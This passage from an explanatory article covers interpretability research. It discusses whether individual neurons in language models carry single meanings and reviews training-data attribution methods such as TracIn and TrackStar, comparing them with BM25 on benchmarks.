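By the mid-2020s many researchers had stopped treating single neurons as the basic unit for understanding a model. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, examined 50 random neurons and found that they typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

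Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this pessimism was mostly a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

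These neurons are a different kind of object from neuron 221. They are the hidden units inside a layer, as Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes explicit. Each computes one number, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the token's vector. Neuron 221 is a coordinate of the vector that receives all these additions. According to Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, theory predicts that such coordinates are no more meaningful than random directions. In practice they have some special status, which Anthropic provisionally attributes to a detail of the training procedure. The near-equal rates for neurons and random directions in BERT are what the theory predicts, and they don't imply that hidden units would do equally badly.

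The 2026 results therefore challenge a broader conclusion that people drew from the 2021 finding, not the finding itself. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the BERT paper among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. In this work for Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap look at both what activates a hidden unit and what the unit adds to the model's output. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. For both of these seemingly unrelated inputs, it pushes the model towards "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

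The choice of dataset can still mislead, even when a neuron mainly represents one thing. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In a corpus that never mentions the ship, the top-activating sentences would presumably make it look like a neuron for steam engines. Something similar may explain part of the BERT result, since in most comparisons a neuron reached higher activations on one corpus than on the other. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that individual neurons had several meanings over a broad range of activation values, but that their strongest activations could be as specific as features from a separately trained network.

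Tigges and colleagues didn't only read examples, but also tested the descriptions drawn from them. They had AI agents describe each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Random text is an easy comparison, but writing new text tests a description outside the dataset that produced it, which is close to what the BERT team recommended. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

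Their claim that only a few neurons matter at a time may not apply to every model. They could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations for each token, leaving 7.8%, with only a 2.9% rise in the loss. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons per token. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons in total because it has far more of them.

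Other researchers doubt how much the findings explain. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. That was in October, before the companion paper appeared. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike anything in the training data.

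## Tracing a model's facts to its training examples

Bolukbasi's fact-tracing work compares gradients instead of word or sentence vectors. A training text gives factual support to a model's statement if it states or entails the same fact, which a reader can check without the model. It has influence if training on it changes the probability that the model makes the statement.

A result from Chang and colleagues illustrates the difference. They looked for the passage that most influenced a model to complete "Disneyland is named after" with "Walt Disney". Their method ranked a passage about Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw, first. This passage doesn't support the fact about Disneyland, but it may have made the model more likely to continue "is named after" with a person's name.

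### How TracIn scores a training example

The most direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Training a large language model even once is expensive, so researchers estimate influence from gradients instead. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues adapted TracIn, a method from 2020.

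After a small training step on an example z, the loss on a query q, such as the prompt about Disneyland with its answer, falls by roughly the size of the step times the dot product of their gradients. TracIn adds up these dot products:

Influence(z, q) = Σ g_k(z) · g_k(q)

The sum runs over several checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, and g_k is the gradient at checkpoint k. Researchers call the examples with the highest scores proponents.

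As with word vectors, the plain dot product favours long gradients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query's gradient is (1, 0), a long irrelevant passage has the gradient (3, 4) and a relevant sentence has (0.9, 0.1). The dot product with the query is 3 for the irrelevant passage and 0.9 for the relevant sentence. Dividing by the gradients' lengths gives cosines of 0.6 and 0.99, which puts the relevant sentence first. Akyürek and colleagues therefore used the cosine at each checkpoint.

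### The 2022 benchmark

Testing such a method requires knowing which examples taught the model a fact, and nobody knows this for pretraining. Akyürek and colleagues therefore taught a model new facts themselves, by fine-tuning mT5, a multilingual Google model, on Wikipedia sentences with one name blanked out. Its accuracy on questions about the facts rose from 24% to 47%. They then tested the methods on facts that mT5 had learned during fine-tuning, and treated the sentences that stated each fact as its true proponents.

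For comparison, they used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 does not use the language model. They also tried comparing the model's internal vectors for the query and each text.

The main score, the mean reciprocal rank, was an average over queries. Each query contributes 1 divided by the position of the first true proponent in the method's ranking. If the first true proponents for three queries are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. The 2022 figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

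| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.55 | 87.69 |
| TracIn | 62.38 | 100.00 |
| Internal vectors | 64.29 | 99.58 |
| TracIn and internal vectors combined | 67.66 | 100.00 |

On real facts, a formula from the 1990s that doesn't use the model at all outperformed every method based on the model. This was partly because the questions and the supporting sentences shared many words. Another reason is what the team calls saturation. Once a model gives the right answer a probability close to 1, its loss and gradient are both almost zero, which leaves TracIn little to compare. mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so the model may have come close to learning some of the facts before fine-tuning.

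The invented facts removed both problems. They linked made-up entities that each had four names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", so a supporting sentence often used a different name from the one in the question. mT5 couldn't answer any of these questions before fine-tuning and answered 81% afterwards.

TracIn scored 62.38 on real facts with pretraining checkpoints, but only 48.56 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, when the model learned the facts. This is odd, because a method that identified causes should do best on checkpoints from the time of learning. Saturation may explain some of the difference, but much of the higher score probably comes from general similarity between texts.

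All the model-based scores are also upper bounds. Computing gradients for every training example would have taken too much compute, so the team had each method rank a short list. The list held all the true proponents, BM25's top 100 results, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones. Removing competitors can only raise a true proponent's rank or leave it unchanged. BM25's score is exact because the list includes its top results. A method that lost to BM25 on the short list would therefore also have lost on the full set, but TracIn might not have kept its lead on invented facts. Chang and colleagues later found that the effect can be large. TRAK, an older gradient method, scored 0.401 in their version of the short-list test and 0.001 when ranking all 19.6 million sentences.

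Bolukbasi worked on two related methods in 2023. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) predicted a model's loss after each step of a hypothetical training run, because the influences of examples don't simply add up when examples repeat one another or come in a different order. PRESENCE used each example's influence on its own loss to set its weight in pretraining.

### TrackStar and the full pretraining set

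In October 2024, Chang and colleagues did away with the short list. Their method, TrackStar, compared each query with all 365 million passages of C4, a collection of web text on which they had pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model. TrackStar uses only the final checkpoint and corrects each gradient in four steps:

1. It divides every entry by that entry's typical size, so that a few parameters with habitually large gradients don't dominate.
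2. It multiplies the result by a table of random numbers, which compresses billions of entries to 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products. Even so, the stored gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes.
3. It shrinks the components that many queries have in common, such as those produced by the wording "is located in the following country".
4. It rescales the vector to length 1, so the final scores are cosines.

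In symbols, the vector before rescaling is

G = R^(−1/2) P (g / √V)

where g is the gradient, V holds the average squared size of each entry, P is the random table and R records how the compressed entries vary together. R is a weighted mixture of one estimate from the training passages and one from the queries, with 99% of the weight on the queries in the C4 experiment.

The third step is the main novelty. Suppose a query's compressed gradient is (8, 2), where the first number reflects the question's wording and the second the particular fact. A passage that shares only the wording, (8, 0), has a cosine of 0.97 with the query, and one that shares only the fact, (0, 2), has a cosine of 0.24. If the two numbers have typical sizes of 8 and 1 across queries, dividing by those sizes turns the query into (1, 2) and the passages into (1, 0) and (0, 2). The cosines become 0.45 and 0.89, so the passage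 about the fact now ranks first.

The team tested the methods on 5,415 facts. A separate language model judged whether a passage supported a fact, with error rates of 13% on passages it accepted and 11% on those it rejected. To measure influence, the team trained the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each fact. The changes are in percentage points, since they are differences in probability, although the paper prints them with a per cent sign.

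| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was about twice as good at finding supporting passages, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much as BM25's did. Most of the improvement came from using the cosine, as shown by the two middle gradient rows, which leave out some of TrackStar's corrections. These scores aren't comparable with those of 2022, which came from short lists, a different model and different questions.

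BM25's mistakes don't fully explain the gap. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while training on the sentences TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90. So a passage that states a fact can affect the model less than one that doesn't.

However, a training step at the end of pretraining measures only how much a passage changes the model at that point. A passage that taught the model the fact months earlier may now have little effect. The test also favours gradient methods, because a training step follows the gradient and TrackStar chose its passages by comparing gradients. The test therefore gives good evidence that TrackStar finds passages that can change the model, but weaker evidence that the model learned the fact from them.

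### What the influential passages contained

For facts whose two names occurred together between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages supported the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names. The model correctly predicted that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. Chang and colleagues suggest that when the model hasn't learned about a person, it may rely on associations between names and countries.

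Other passages supported the answer indirectly. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage didn't mention his language but gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which "Dutch" is a reasonable inference. Some results were irrelevant. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded advertised a podcast about what Happy Gilmore did next. The team suspects that long or repetitive passages can build up a high score from many slightly relevant words.

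The gap between influence and support narrowed as models grew. The team trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and TrackStar's top passages were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer. This suggests that better models rely more on texts that state a fact. The gap was still wide at 8 billion parameters, though, and three model sizes are too few to predict the size at which it would close.

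The team also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found at least one passage that supported the model's answer, often because the answer was right in another sense. For example, the model's answer for Ricky Gervais was "actor" when the answer key had "comedian", and it put Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, though both countries have one. A larger share of the passages only partly matched the names in the question, which suggests that the model was guessing from incomplete information. This distinction is useful for debugging because a false statement in the training data calls for a different remedy from a bad guess.

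### Later tests of TrackStar and BM25

BM25's lead depends heavily on shared words. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to make the texts harder to find by matching words. With the language model Pythia-1B, the best gradient method then found 50% of the supporting texts in its top 50 results, against 31% for BM25. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, gradient cosine scored 63% and BM25 scored 31%. But comparing the model's internal vectors also scored 63% there, and the plain gradient dot product did worse than BM25. Reducing the word overlap therefore favored methods that use the model, but not gradient methods in particular. Jiao and colleagues didn't test TrackStar.

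In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as functions that always return the same value. BM25 again did well in every setting, because each function had a distinctive name. TrackStar never found as much as 35% of the supporting documents. Most gradient methods did as badly, and the two that started well got worse when more documents supported the same fact.

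Yu and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. The evidence in a document usually sits in a few words, and averaging over the whole document drowns it out. The usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to a word, the gradient of −log p equals (1 − p) times the gradient of another measure, the negative log-odds:

−log(p / (1 − p))

When the model gives a word a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is therefore only a hundredth as long as the log-odds gradient. This is the saturation problem from 2022 at the level of single words, and it most affects the words the model has learned best.

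Their remedy is to use the log-odds gradient for each word and count only the highest-scoring words in each document. On average, this raised the share of supporting documents found by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 points for the plain dot product. Chang and colleagues had also tried log-odds gradients and found that the ordinary loss worked better, but they blame much of TRAK's failure on applying the correction to whole passages instead of single words.

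Yu and colleagues also used the real facts of the 2022 benchmark, removing the texts that each method ranked highest and retraining the model. With the log-odds change, accuracy fell further for all three methods they tried, in one case by 40% instead of 8%, which is direct evidence of influence. But TrackStar wasn't among the three, and all these experiments involve fine-tuning and mostly short answers, so nobody yet knows how much the log-odds change would help on a pretraining set like C4.

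TrackStar itself has done less well when tested by retraining. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released a software library for data attribution that includes the first open-source version of TrackStar. They fine-tuned the small model GPT-2, retrained it 400 times on different data and compared the actual changes in its loss with the changes each method predicted. TrackStar's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the actual changes. The best method, MAGIC, reached 0.98 by working backwards through every step of training. MAGIC needs the full training history, whereas TrackStar needs only the finished model and can reuse its stored gradients for new queries. Quirke and colleagues attribute TrackStar's low score to its compression of the gradients, but the score is still a reason not to treat a TrackStar ranking as a list of causes.

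Researchers have begun to use the two methods together. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how advocacy on Wikipedia affects language models, ran both on 72 documents. Because MAGIC's scores depend on the order of the documents in training, the researchers repeated the MAGIC analysis with five orders.

### From tracing facts to choosing data

The computation required for attribution is becoming less of an obstacle. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a method called LoRIF extends gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters by storing each gradient more compactly. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a way to save the gradients that training already computes, which avoids one or two further passes over the data.

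Lack of access is a harder problem to solve, since companies rarely publish their models' parameters. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained substitute models on the same data and found that these gave useful scores if they belonged to the same family of architectures as the original. An outsider would still need the training data to use this method.

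OLMoTrace, a simpler tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's own open models for word-for-word matches with their output. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the output. The search can also miss passages that influenced the output without sharing its words. For example, a search for "Disneyland" would not have found the Gerlaw City passage.

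In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution research should be judged by whether it helps developers decide what to train on next. A list of influential examples isn't enough, because a text the model has already learned from may be useless for further training. They want researchers to work out what the influential texts have in common, turn that into a rule for selecting data and test the rule on new data. They cite TrackStar's finding about non-supporting passages as an example of the unexpected dependencies that attribution can reveal.

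Their paper reports no new experiments, but it says their position would fail if such rules didn't beat less compute-intensive ways of selecting data when both get the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the rule. An earlier comparison by Jiao and colleagues suggests that beating those methods will be difficult. They selected extra pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on seven tests. Random selection scored 49.8, and gradient cosine scored 50.3 with eleven times as much compute. A simple classifier that picks out educational text scored 50.6 with 7% more compute than random selection.
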